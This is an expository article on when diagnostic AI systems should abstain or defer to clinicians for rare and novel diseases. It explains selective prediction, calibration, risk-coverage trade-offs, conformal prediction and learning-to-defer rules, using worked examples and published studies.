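# Rare and novel disease diagnosis as a test of when AI should defer

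## Rare and new diseases, and what deferral means

In the European Union, a disease counts as rare if it affects no more than 5 in every 10,000 people. Doctors know of thousands of rare diseases, most of them genetic, and occasionally encounter a disease that nobody has described before. AI systems that suggest diagnoses learn mostly from past cases, so their training prepares them least for patients with rare or new diseases. Deferral means passing a decision to a person, a test or another system better placed to make it. Since at least 1970, computer scientists have studied when a program should withhold its answer. The two dominant approaches now are selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and learning to defer, in which a system is trained to choose, case by case, between its own answer and an expert's. Rare and new diseases test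 both approaches because the system has to detect that a case lies beyond what its training covered.

### One patient and four possible answers

*A new coronavirus associated with human respiratory disease in China* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a 41-year-old seafood market worker admitted to the Central Hospital of Wuhan on 26 December 2019. He had been ill for six days with fever, a dry cough, chest tightness and weakness. Scans showed abnormal patches in both lungs. Tests ruled out influenza, adenovirus, two bacteria that commonly cause pneumonia, and other usual causes. The doctors gave him an antibiotic, the influenza drug oseltamivir and a steroid. He did not improve, went into intensive care after three days of treatment, and was transferred to another hospital six days after admission.

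A diagnostic model trained that autumn could not have named COVID-19 from his record. It could have named the nearest known disease (some other viral pneumonia), reported that it had no diagnosis, asked for a further test, or referred the man to someone else. His doctors did something close to all four. They gave him drugs that suited the nearest known infections, their negative tests left the cause open, and the hospital transferred him. No specialist at the second hospital could have recognised the virus, because nobody had yet described it. Meanwhile, a laboratory in Shanghai found the answer by sequencing all the RNA in fluid washed from his lungs, a method that needs no prior guess about the cause. The longest stretch it assembled, about 30,000 letters, was 89.1% identical to a known bat coronavirus.

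A system abstains when it gives no answer or declines to endorse one. It defers when it also sends the decision to a particular person, test or system. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes the two by what happens afterwards, since methods for learning to defer usually model how well the human expert who receives the case performs, whereas an abstaining system may just withhold an automated action.

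In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) argue that "abstain" also blurs two situations that call for different next steps, one where more evidence might settle the diagnosis and one where a clinician should take over. They took 50 synthetic cases, revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the evidence in each, and had three language models choose between diagnosing, asking for one more item and handing over to a clinician. The prompts did not indicate how much evidence remained. At least two models chose differently in 137 of the 200 combinations of case and evidence level. One of the three, a Qwen model, still asked for more in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence. Much of this would have been hidden if the models could only answer or abstain.

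### How rare diseases add up

In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (2019), Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues analysed Orphanet, a European reference database, which then listed 6,172 distinct rare diseases. About 72% were genetic. Of the diseases with a recorded age of onset, 70% began only in childhood. Totals depend on what counts as one disease and on how each country defines "rare". The 1983 American law set the limit at 200,000 patients nationwide, then 86 per 100,000 people, while the European limit is 50 per 100,000. The WHO Executive Board's *Rare Diseases* (2025), a draft resolution that the World Health Assembly later adopted, gives over 7,000 diseases and more than 300 million patients.

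Rare diseases together affect many people because there are so many of these diseases. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues added up the prevalence of the 3,585 diseases with usable figures and estimated that they affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people. They left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, so the true share is probably higher. Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026) applied much the same method to newer data in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* and put the world total at 302 to 486 million.

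Most rare disease patients have one of a small number of diseases. In the 2019 analysis, 390 diseases accounted for more than 98% of the patients, while 84.5% of the diseases affected fewer than one person in a million. An AI system that handled those 390 diseases well would serve nearly every rare disease patient even if it failed on most rare diseases. For about 2,500 of the diseases, the only prevalence data in Orphanet were reports of single cases, so a model would have very little to train on. The rarest diseases are called "ultra-rare", which one definition sets at fewer than 1 person in 100,000 and another at fewer than 1 in a million.

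Getting a diagnosis often takes years. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in 41 European countries and found a mean of 4.7 years between first symptoms and confirmed diagnosis. The median was only about nine months, but a quarter of respondents waited more than five years, which raised the mean. Patients typically saw a doctor within months, so most of the delay arose inside the health system. About 22% consulted eight or more professionals, and 73% reported at least one misdiagnosis, including cases where doctors dismissed the symptoms or thought they were psychological.

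The respondents came largely through patient organisations and social media, and all of them were eventually diagnosed, so the survey may overstate or understate the delay. For comparison, *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* covers 7,909 patients in southern Italy and reports a mean delay of 3.4 years, with 46% waiting longer than one year. That mean is shorter than the survey's figure but of the same order of magnitude.

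### Three kinds of unfamiliar case

A case can be unfamiliar to a model because its disease appeared rarely in the training data, was known to medicine but missing from the data, or was unknown even to medicine. A warning signal that detects one of these situations can miss another.

A rare disease is at least on the list of diagnoses the system can give, but the model has few examples of it and may score it about the same as a more common disease that resembles it. The natural warning sign is then a low top score or a small margin between the top two scores. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call holding back on such grounds ambiguity rejection. It covers cases in which the model cannot recover the true relation between findings and diagnosis, for instance because the decisive finding is missing from the record. However, scores learned from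 a handful of patients may themselves be unreliable.

A disease missing from the training data can defeat that signal. Many classifiers divide 100% of their probability among the diseases on their list. If the correct disease is not on the list, the classifier can still give almost all of the probability to one wrong disease, leaving a wide margin over the others. The warning has to come from comparing the patient with the training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call novelty rejection. A separate filter can do this before the diagnostic model runs, since it only has to measure how much the new case differs from the training cases. The boundary between novelty and ambiguity is less clear than the names suggest, because *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) counts regions with "little or no training data" as novel, which would include many rare diseases too.

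Looking up the missing disease is another remedy, because somebody has already described it. Phenotype rankers, programs that compare a patient's recorded findings with a catalogue of curated disease or gene profiles, can cover a disease as soon as curators add it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a review by Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026), describes a specially trained model that ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when the disease was in its training set and in 7.0% when it was not. On diseases outside the training set, a system that retrieved outside information did better, at 13.8%, which is still poor.

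Neither a catalogue nor a specialist can name a disease that is new to medicine, and the patient may not look unusual. According to *A pneumonia outbreak associated with a new coronavirus of probable bat origin*, doctors in Wuhan correctly recognised a viral pneumonia from the symptoms, blood counts and scans. The warning came from looking at the patients as a group. The usual tests found no cause, and most of the early patients had a link to the same market.

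VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disease of older adults, mostly men, was discovered in a similar way. *Unveiling the clinical spectrum of relapsing polychondritis* recounts that doctors often mistook it for a treatment-resistant case of relapsing polychondritis, an inflammation of cartilage, sometimes for years. Beck, Ferrada and colleagues (2021) describe the search that identified it in *Abstracts from the ISSAID 2021 Periodic Congress*. They searched gene sequences from 2,560 people with inflammation-related diagnoses for harmful mutations in more than 800 related genes, and identified 60 men with mutations in the same gene, UBA1. A model that examines one patient at a time can't detect a pattern like that. It would need a record of unexplained cases and someone to send them to.

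Diseases also move between these groups. VEXAS was unknown to medicine until researchers published the first 25 cases in 2020. A model trained in 2019 has no information about it unless someone retrains the model or connects it to a newer source. For a model trained today, VEXAS is rare but no longer new.

### Confidence, coverage and accuracy in ten patients

Suppose a model diagnoses ten patients and attaches a confidence to each diagnosis. The numbers are invented.

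| Patient | Disease | Stated confidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | common | 96% | right |
| 2 | common | 94% | right |
| 3 | rare | 90% | wrong |
| 4 | common | 85% | right |
| 5 | common | 80% | right |
| 6 | common | 75% | right |
| 7 | rare | 60% | right |
| 8 | common | 50% | wrong |
| 9 | common | 40% | right |
| 10 | rare | 30% | wrong |

If the model answers every case, seven of its ten answers are right. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 70%, it answers patients 1 to 6, so its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 60%. Five of those six answers are right, so its selective accuracy, the share of answered cases it gets right, is 83%. The one error is patient 3, whose rare disease the model misdiagnosed with 90% confidence. Raising the threshold to 92% would remove that error but also three correct answers, so selective accuracy would rise to 100% and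 coverage would fall to 20%.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Here the average confidence is 70% and the model is right 70% of the time, so it is well calibrated overall, but not within each group. On the three rare diseases the average confidence is 60% and one answer is right; on the seven common ones it is 74% and six are right. The 70% threshold then harms the rare group, because it lets through the confident mistake on patient 3 and holds back the group's only correct answer, on patient 7. This can happen outside toy examples. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which differences in calibration between conditions made abstention harmful for the under-represented ones, even though the overall calibration error looked small.

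Discrimination is how well a score ranks one class of cases above another. The usual measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect. The ten patients yield 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.71. A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. Discrimination strongly affects how far a threshold can raise accuracy.

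When a model defers, overall accuracy also depends on whoever takes the case. Suppose the model refers patients 7 to 10 to a specialist, and would have been right about two of them itself. If the specialist gets three right, the model and specialist together are right about eight of the ten patients, one more than the model alone. If the specialist gets only two right, the referrals don't improve accuracy.

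### Diagnosis as a test of deferral

In rare disease, a later genetic test often shows whether a withheld answer would have been correct, which nobody ever learns in many fields. Researchers can then go back over the patient's record. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* for 113 patients with confirmed diagnoses. They gave their model, RaDaR, each patient's record as it stood at each visit and compared its suggestions with the visit at which doctors first recorded suspecting the final disease. The same method can show at which visit a referral would have helped. Such studies usually report recall@k, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions.

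The harms of diagnostic error are also fairly well documented. In Faye and colleagues' survey, 68% of misdiagnosed patients said the error delayed proper care, and 52% said they received inappropriate care. A study in Galicia, summarised in the review *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, found that patients with delays of more than five years were less independent in daily life and used more health care, though this may be partly because complicated illness takes longer to diagnose. Late referral also delays diagnosis. *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases*, a study of 1,216 patients in the Spanish registry, attributes about 30% of diagnostic delays of over a year to waits of more than six months for a referral after the first visit.

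Needless referrals can be counted too. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, built to flag possible rare disease at a first visit. The system has an AUROC of 0.917 for telling rare disease patients from others. At its chosen threshold, it flags 77.8% of the rare cases and correctly leaves 93.5% of the rest unflagged. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 had a rare disease, those rates would mean 39 correct flags, 11 missed patients and about 62 false alarms. A higher share of flags, about 82%, were correct in the published test, largely because about a quarter of the cases in the dataset were rare diseases, far more than an ordinary clinic would see.

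RareAlert's data also have a weakness common to the whole field. The researchers found their rare disease candidates in published case reports and took further cases from hospital records, so the two groups may differ partly in how the cases are written up. Published cases raise a worse problem for a test of unfamiliarity, because a language model may have been trained on them. A model that recalls a case report can name an obscure disease without being able to handle an unfamiliar patient. Nguyen and colleagues found a risk that test cases had leaked into training data in 18 of the 19 results they reviewed, and none of the studies had followed new patients forward in time.

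The other difficulty is that the specialist may not know either. The RaDaR patients had been ill for an average of 40 months before reaching one of the two hospitals in the study, and 96% had already sought help elsewhere. Doctors at these hospitals still needed four or five visits, spread over nearly six months, before they suspected the right disease. The researchers had selected patients who had made several visits without a diagnosis, so these cases were harder than most. Still, Faye and colleagues' respondents reported a mean delay of 4.3 years if they reached a centre of expertise and 5.4 years if they did not. A benchmark that scores every referral as correct assumes that some specialist has the answer, which may not be true for the rarest diseases.

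## Selective prediction: what a confidence threshold can and cannot do

### When an answer is worth the risk

Even when the specialist knows the answer, deferring makes the patient wait and gives someone extra work. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives a rule for when to defer. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a deferral has a loss of d, a number between 0 and 1. If the first diagnosis has probability q of being right, the expected loss is 1 − q for answering and d for deferring. The system should therefore answer when 1 − q is no more than d, or equivalently when q is at least 1 − d.

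If a referral is a fifth as bad as a misdiagnosis, the confidence threshold is 80%. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* that probabilities of 88% and 96% then lead to the same decision, so a system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below 80%. In the ten-patient example above, counting each deferral as 0.3 of an error gives the 70% threshold. One error and four deferrals then total 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, compared with 3 for answering every case and 2.4 for the stricter threshold of 92%.

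Few hospitals could put a number on how bad a referral is relative to a misdiagnosis, but Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that they don't need one. A hospital can instead set the highest error rate it will accept among the answered cases and maximize the number of answers, or set the share of cases it wants answered and minimize errors. Both versions lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks the cases by their probability of error and answers those below a cut-off. If several cases fall exactly on the cut-off, the system may have to choose at random which of them to answer. This matters for models that produce only a few distinct confidence values.

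All of this assumes that the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these are usually unavailable in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. This is hard to do for rare diseases, because setting each disease's threshold requires data from patients who had it, and there are few of them.

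### The risk-coverage curve

Loosening the threshold raises coverage and usually the error rate too. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named this the risk-coverage trade-off. "Risk" is the average loss on the answered cases, so if each error counts as 1, it equals 1 minus the selective accuracy. A deferred diagnosis can be kept as a low-confidence candidate for an expert to review, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) suggests for identifying molecules.

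The table below shows some points on the curve for the ten invented patients. The last column shows what the risk would have been if the model had ranked all seven of its right answers above its three wrong ones.

| Patients answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 30% | 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 0% |
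| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 30% |

The risk jumps at patient 3, the confident misdiagnosis, and then falls as correct diagnoses are added. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the distance between the actual and the perfect curve the selective-classification gap. They trace it to five possible sources: findings that don't determine the diagnosis, a model too simple to learn the relation between them, a score that ranks cases badly, a small test sample, and flawed training or data that has changed since.

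Recalibration, a common repair, does little to improve the ranking of cases. A hospital that finds its model is right only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence can relabel 90% as 60% and adjust the other values to match. As long as the relabelling keeps the cases in the same order, every point on the curve stays where it was. Rabanser and Papernot found that improving the order required more informative scores, such as those drawn from the model's internal features or from several models at once. Recalibration still helps anyone applying Chow's rule, because it changes which point on the curve a threshold of 80% selects.

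### A ceiling that no confidence score can raise

Even a perfect ranking can only select from the right answers that the model has produced. Let a model face N cases, get a fraction p of them right if it answers them all, and answer a fraction c. It gives cN answers. The right ones among these can't outnumber the right answers that exist, pN, or the answers given, cN. Dividing by cN gives

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c).

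*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this well-known bound as a first check on whether a diagnostic system can meet a given target.

The best of the eight small language models that Jiang and colleagues tested had a base accuracy of 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases, which means about 46 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. At 10% coverage, the model answers for 100 of those patients. At most 46 of the answers can be right, and only if the confidence score ranks all 46 correct answers among the top 100. A score no better than chance would select about five. Calibration, better uncertainty estimates or a better threshold can therefore only move accuracy at this coverage within the range from about 5% to 46%. If a hospital wants half the answers to be right, the model can answer for at most 92 patients.

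A much larger model reached a base accuracy of 22.4% in the same tests, or 224 right answers among 1,000 patients. At 10% coverage, the model answers only 100 patients, so the ceiling on its accuracy is 100%. The ceiling falls below 100% once the model answers more than 224 patients, and at 50% coverage it is 44.8%.

A selective accuracy of t at coverage c is impossible unless p is at least t × c. Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a model can reach the target. If the 4.6% model answers only 2% or 3% of patients, its selective accuracy could be as high as 100%, but Jiang and colleagues found that the answers selected by its stated confidence were right about 11% of the time.

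The check also depends on using the right p. A model that correctly diagnoses 40% of a mixed group of patients passes easily at 10% coverage, even if it correctly diagnoses almost none of the ultra-rare cases. A hospital can't separate those patients out in advance, because it would need their diagnoses to do so.

The ceiling rises if the model offers a list. The 4.6% model had the correct disease among its first five suggestions in 8.4% of cases, so at 10% coverage up to 84 of 100 lists could contain it, though a clinician would have five diseases to consider for each patient. The other options are a more accurate model, a lower target, or sending the case to an expert, who may supply a correct diagnosis that the model doesn't have.

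### Is the first candidate right, or is any candidate right?

If the ceiling is high enough, the hospital still has to choose a confidence score. Jiang and colleagues argue that people use the top score for two separate decisions: whether the first candidate is correct, and whether the list contains a correct candidate at all, which they call presence. A correct first candidate implies presence, but the correct disease can also be fourth on the list.

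Their argument starts by splitting each candidate's score into a part b that all candidates share for that patient and a part r that belongs to the candidate:

score of candidate i = b + rᵢ

The top score is then b + r₁. The margin is (b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂, so b cancels.

In a phenotype ranker, b depends heavily on how many findings the doctors recorded. Every disease has more chances to score points when a patient has twenty findings than when a patient has three. In a ranker that Jiang and colleagues built, input features like this explained 92% of the variation in the top score.

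| Patient | Situation | First score | Second score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | many findings, two diseases fit about equally well | 58 | 57 | 1 |
| B | few findings, one disease fits much better | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| C | the patient's disease is not on the list | 9 | 3 | 6 |

A threshold on the top score would accept patient A's diagnosis first, even though A's two leading diseases are almost equally likely. The margin between the top two scores puts B ahead of A, which is sensible, but it also puts C ahead of A, and C's first candidate is certainly wrong. All of C's scores are low because every disease fits badly, and subtracting one score from another removes that warning sign. B's scores are also fairly low, but only because the doctors recorded little. The overall level of a patient's scores therefore depends both on whether the true disease is among the candidates and on irrelevant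 factors, so the top score can detect a missing disease only if those factors vary little.

Other comparisons among the candidates have the same problem. The top score minus the average of the rest, for example, also cancels b. To recover the useful part of b, a system needs something from outside the list, such as a scale that means the same thing for every patient, or an estimate, based on the patient's record, of how high the scores should be.

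The margin doesn't remove all the influence of record-keeping either, because more findings also allow larger gaps between the candidates' scores. Jiang and colleagues' ranker endorsed a diagnosis for none of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, compared with 24.6% of patients with more than fifteen. Yet it was correct for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven. A margin threshold can therefore exclude patients at their first appointment, when little has been recorded.

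### Tests with the right answer removed

The rare disease benchmark that Jiang and colleagues used always includes the correct diagnosis among the candidates, so they used two other tasks to test cases where the right answer might be missing. In SciFact, the search program ColBERTv2 looks through 5,183 scientific abstracts for evidence on 300 claims. In entity linking, a program matches 12,741 mentions of diseases in medical papers to entries in a disease vocabulary. The researchers deleted a random 10%, 25% or 50% of the abstracts or entries, which left some claims and mentions with no right answer.

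The entity-linking experiment compared two scoring methods. SapBERT, a language model, measures how similar two terms are in meaning, on a fixed scale. BM25, an older keyword method, adds up points for shared words, with more for rare ones, so a mention full of rare words can score highly against many entries. The table gives the AUROC of each signal after 25% of the candidates were deleted.

| Task and scoring method | Question | Top score | Margin |
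|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, ColBERTv2 | Is any right candidate present? | 0.717 | 0.680 |
| SciFact, ColBERTv2 | Is the first candidate right? | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| Entity linking, SapBERT | Is any right candidate present? | 0.841 | 0.787 |
| Entity linking, SapBERT | Is the first candidate right? | 0.869 | 0.831 |
| Entity linking, BM25 | Is any right candidate present? | 0.657 | 0.721 |
| Entity linking, BM25 | Is the first candidate right? | 0.760 | 0.808 |

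The SciFact results fit the theory best. At all three deletion rates, the margin was better than the top score for judging whether the first candidate was correct, but worse for judging whether the correct answer was present at all. With SapBERT, the margin helps little on either question, which also makes sense because a fixed scale leaves almost no shared part to cancel.

The researchers had predicted before the test that the margin would be a worse measure of presence than the top score with both scoring methods. With BM25, however, the margin did better at two of the three deletion rates. Their explanation is that BM25's top score mostly reflects how many rare words the mention contains, so it is a poor measure of presence. When they subtracted an estimate of that effect, calculated from the mention alone, the AUROC for presence rose to 0.767, higher than for either signal in the table.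 They made this correction after seeing the prediction fail, but it follows from the same split of b into useful and irrelevant parts, and it worked at every deletion rate.

These numbers should be read cautiously, partly because neither task involves diagnosing patients. Deleting candidates at random also often removes the runner-up, which adds noise to the margin in particular. Subtracting scores always cancels the shared part, b, but how much this weakens the signal varies by task. On SciFact with half the abstracts removed, the top score minus the average of the next nine was still the best signal of presence, at 0.738 against 0.724 for the top score.

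A simpler experiment supports the claim about correctness. For each mention in the entity linking data, the researchers added one random number to all of its candidate scores, which leaves the ranking unchanged. As they made these numbers larger, the top score's AUROC for predicting whether the first candidate was correct fell from 0.773 to 0.531, close to chance, while the margin's AUROC stayed at 0.796.

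The margin is also useful only when the second-highest-scoring answer is a real alternative to the first. When Jiang and colleagues drew ten answers per case from a language model, the top two were the same text in 87.7% of cases, so the gap between their scores carried no usable information.

### Why the scores alone can't settle the choice

Jiang and colleagues proved that no method can always choose correctly between the top score and the margin by examining a system's past scores, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. Their proof uses an example small enough to check by hand.

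Two hypothetical hospitals, East and West, use systems that score candidate diagnoses in the same way. For each patient, the top score is U and the second score is U − V, so the margin is V, where U and V are independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first candidate is right exactly when V is above one half at East, and exactly when U is above one half at West, so base accuracy is 50% at both.

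If each hospital answers half its cases, selecting by margin at East gives 100% accuracy, while selecting by top score gives 50%, because U has no connection with V. At West, the figures are reversed. The two hospitals' scores have exactly the same distribution, so no calculation on the scores could distinguish East from West or determine which signal either hospital should use.

The proof covers only calculations on unlabelled scores. It doesn't apply to someone who also has confirmed diagnoses, reads the patients' records, or changes the scores and observes the effect. The difficulty also occurs outside invented hospitals, as with LIRICAL, a phenotype ranker that reports one ranking in both likelihood ratios and probabilities. For judging the first candidate, the margin's AUROC was 0.056 higher than the top score's when both were measured in likelihood ratios, but 0.281 lower when they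 were measured in probabilities. The margin did worse with probabilities because the leading probability was already at the top of its range in about 80% of cases, which made the gaps meaningless.

### Conformal prediction

Choosing a signal therefore requires cases with confirmed diagnoses. Conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) credits to Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, also uses such cases. It returns a set of diagnoses instead of one and formally guarantees how often the set contains the correct diagnosis. The conformal literature calls this frequency "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a system answers.

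Suppose a hospital has a trained model and 99 further patients with known diagnoses, and wants sets of possible diagnoses that include the correct one 90% of the time. For each of the 99 patients, it computes a misfit score, for instance 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct disease. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.85, each new patient's set contains every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

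The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 99 old patients and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's misfit score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even for a bad model, though a bad model will produce longer sets.

The 90% is an average over patients, so it can hide failures on rare diseases. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, the sets could omit the right diagnosis for all of them and still reach 90% by including it for 94.7% of everyone else. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports a milder version of this problem in photographs of seven skin conditions. Sets for harmless moles contained the right answer more often than the target rate, while sets for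 every other condition, including melanoma, contained it less often.

Setting a separate threshold for each disease would avoid relying on an average guarantee, but it requires calibration patients with each disease. In the standard formula, a disease with fewer than nine calibration patients gets an infinite threshold at the 90% level, so it goes into every patient's set. With thousands of rare diseases, every set would contain thousands of names. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) addresses the same problem in photographs of plants and animals, where one dataset has 8,142 species. Its compromise is to divide the model's probability for each class by how common the class is, which gives rare classes a better chance of entering a set of reasonable size. This still guarantees coverage only on average, not for any single class.

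Coverage is worse for a disease absent from the data, because the sets are drawn from a list that doesn't include it. If a fraction m of patients have such diseases, the sets can contain the right answer at most 1 − m of the time. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, give an example in which, after 100 cases, the next case has an even chance of belonging to a class nobody has seen. Sets designed for 90% coverage then achieve at most 50%. The example satisfies exchangeability, but the method also assumes that the list of classes is complete, and that assumption fails.

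Xie and colleagues propose adding a "joker" to the set when the case may belong to an unseen class. Their test for when to add it is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists use to estimate how likely the next animal is to be from a species they haven't seen yet. The joker shows the doctor that the list may be incomplete, but not which disease might be missing. The method suits a rare disease that happened to be absent from the calibration sample, but it gives no guarantee for a new epidemic such as COVID-19, because patients from before and after its arrival are not exchangeable.

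Statisticians have methods for some changes of this kind. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives calibration cases different weights to limit the effect of data drift over time. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* also uses weights, but requires a good estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed. Neither method can give more weight to a disease that has no cases in the calibration data.

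*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study using tabular data, shows how far results can fall short of the target. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the right answer 83.6% to 99.9% of the time in validation, depending on the task, and 12% to 100% at test time. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they could not show which tasks had lost the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues restored the guarantee for tumour images from unfamiliar hospitals by recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images, but a hospital facing the first cases of a new disease has no such collection.

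### The price of a certified threshold

Some researchers turn conformal prediction into a deferral rule by answering only when the prediction set contains a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues show that this is a mistake, because the guarantee can hold even if every one of those answers is wrong. For a test with two possible results and a 90% guarantee, the method could return both results for 90% of patients and only the wrong result for the other 10%.

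A deferral threshold needs a guarantee about the error rate among answered cases alone. Some statistical procedures provide this by using calibration cases to choose a threshold that keeps that rate below a limit, with a stated confidence. Jiang and colleagues calculated that, for ultra-rare diseases, certifying 80% accuracy with 90% confidence would require about 2,660 answered calibration cases. At 10% coverage, where one patient in ten gets an answer, the hospital would need about 26,600 patients with confirmed ultra-rare diseases. The benchmark, a worldwide collection of published cases, has 4,780.

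Showing that a system meets a lower target takes far fewer answered cases, about 50 for 70% accuracy and about 20 for 60%, mainly because the target is further below what the system achieves. Jiang and colleagues' ranker was right on 81% of the cases in its most confident tenth. Showing that its accuracy is above 80% requires an estimate precise to within one percentage point, while showing that it is above 70% allows a margin of eleven points.

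Even 26,600 is optimistic, because it treats every patient as independent evidence. A system tends to get patients with the same disease right or wrong together. In one set of test cases covering 207 diseases, the cases carried only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones, about a third of the nominal number. When Jiang and colleagues set the threshold on some diseases and tested it on others, allowing for this clustering, the error rate exceeded the promised limit in 11% to 44% of random splits. The procedure is supposed to fail in no more than 10%. Hospitals regularly see diseases that none of their calibration patients had, so they should expect failure rates in that range.

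## Learning to defer: choosing between the model and a clinician

Learning to defer takes into account the accuracy of the clinician who will receive the case, which usually requires records of past expert decisions. A confidence threshold does not depend on the recipient, so it defers the same cases to a specialist who has seen the disease dozens of times as to a general practitioner who has never heard of it.

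### The rule for choosing

For each patient, a classifier reads the record, x, and proposes a diagnosis. An expert would also give one if asked. A second function, the rejector, picks which of them decides. Errors count as in Chow's rule, with a loss of 1 for a wrong final diagnosis, but the fixed loss for deferring gives way to the expert's own errors plus a fee for asking, f. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier's first diagnosis is right for patients with this record, and e(x) the probability that the expert's is. The expected loss is 1 − p(x) if the classifier decides and 1 − e(x) + f if the expert does, so the system should defer when

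e(x) − f > p(x).

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this for a fee of zero and notes that a fee is easy to add. The expert may know things that aren't in the record, for instance from examining the patient, so e(x) can be higher than any model's accuracy.

The model's confidence is at best an estimate of p(x), which is half of the comparison. It is enough to decide when to defer only if the expert is equally accurate on every case, because deferring then has a constant loss and the rule reduces to Chow's. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved this equivalence and gave a medical example in which it fails. If a model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who would take over is wrong about them even more often, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

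The same thing can happen with a rare disease. Suppose that for some kind of case, a model is right 30% of the time, a general practitioner 10% and a specialist centre 50%. The hospital attaches no penalty to asking the practitioner, but it counts the time and travel of a referral to the centre as equivalent to losing 10 percentage points of accuracy.

| Who decides | Chance of being right | Cost of asking | Expected loss |
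|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 30% | 0 | 0.70 |
| General practitioner | 10% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Specialist centre | 50% | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The model should refer these patients to the centre rather than the practitioner. A system with an 80% confidence threshold would defer all of them, and if they went to the practitioner, correct diagnoses per 100 patients would fall from 30 to 10. The centre would diagnose 50 correctly, which counts as 40 after a 10-point penalty for referral. If the penalty were more than 20 points, or if the model were right more than 40% of the time, the model should diagnose the patients itself.

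The general rule in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) is to choose the expert whose expected error plus fee is lowest, however many experts there are. This assumes that clinicians do as well on referred cases as on any others, which experiments need to test.

### Training the classifier and the rejector together

Nobody knows p(x) and e(x) in advance, so a system has to learn them, or at least learn which is larger. Madras and colleagues gave a neural network two outputs for each case, a prediction and a probability of deferring, π. Their joint loss for a case is

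(1 − π) × (model's loss) + π × (decision-maker's loss).

Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 30% and the decision-maker gives it 50%. With the usual logarithmic loss, the model's loss is 1.20 and the decision-maker's is 0.69. The joint loss is 1.10 at π = 0.2 and 0.74 at π = 0.9, so training raises π for cases like this one and lowers it for cases where the decision-maker does worse than the model. In use, the system defers when π is above 0.5.

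Madras and colleagues had no recorded human decisions, so they simulated them. In one test, they used health insurance records to predict whether a patient had any of a list of serious conditions. A second network, which was also given the patient's main diagnosis group, stood in for the doctor, and the researchers reversed 30% of its decisions for men. The system learned to defer more often for women, for whom the stand-in was reliable. A comparison system that deferred based only on its own uncertainty adapted much less.

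Mozannar and Sontag found a technical weakness in the joint loss using small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. A large network can nearly memorise its training images, so its training loss approaches zero while the expert's does not change. In their implementation, the system learned never to defer. They also proved that, with more than two possible answers, minimising this kind of loss does not always lead to the best rule.

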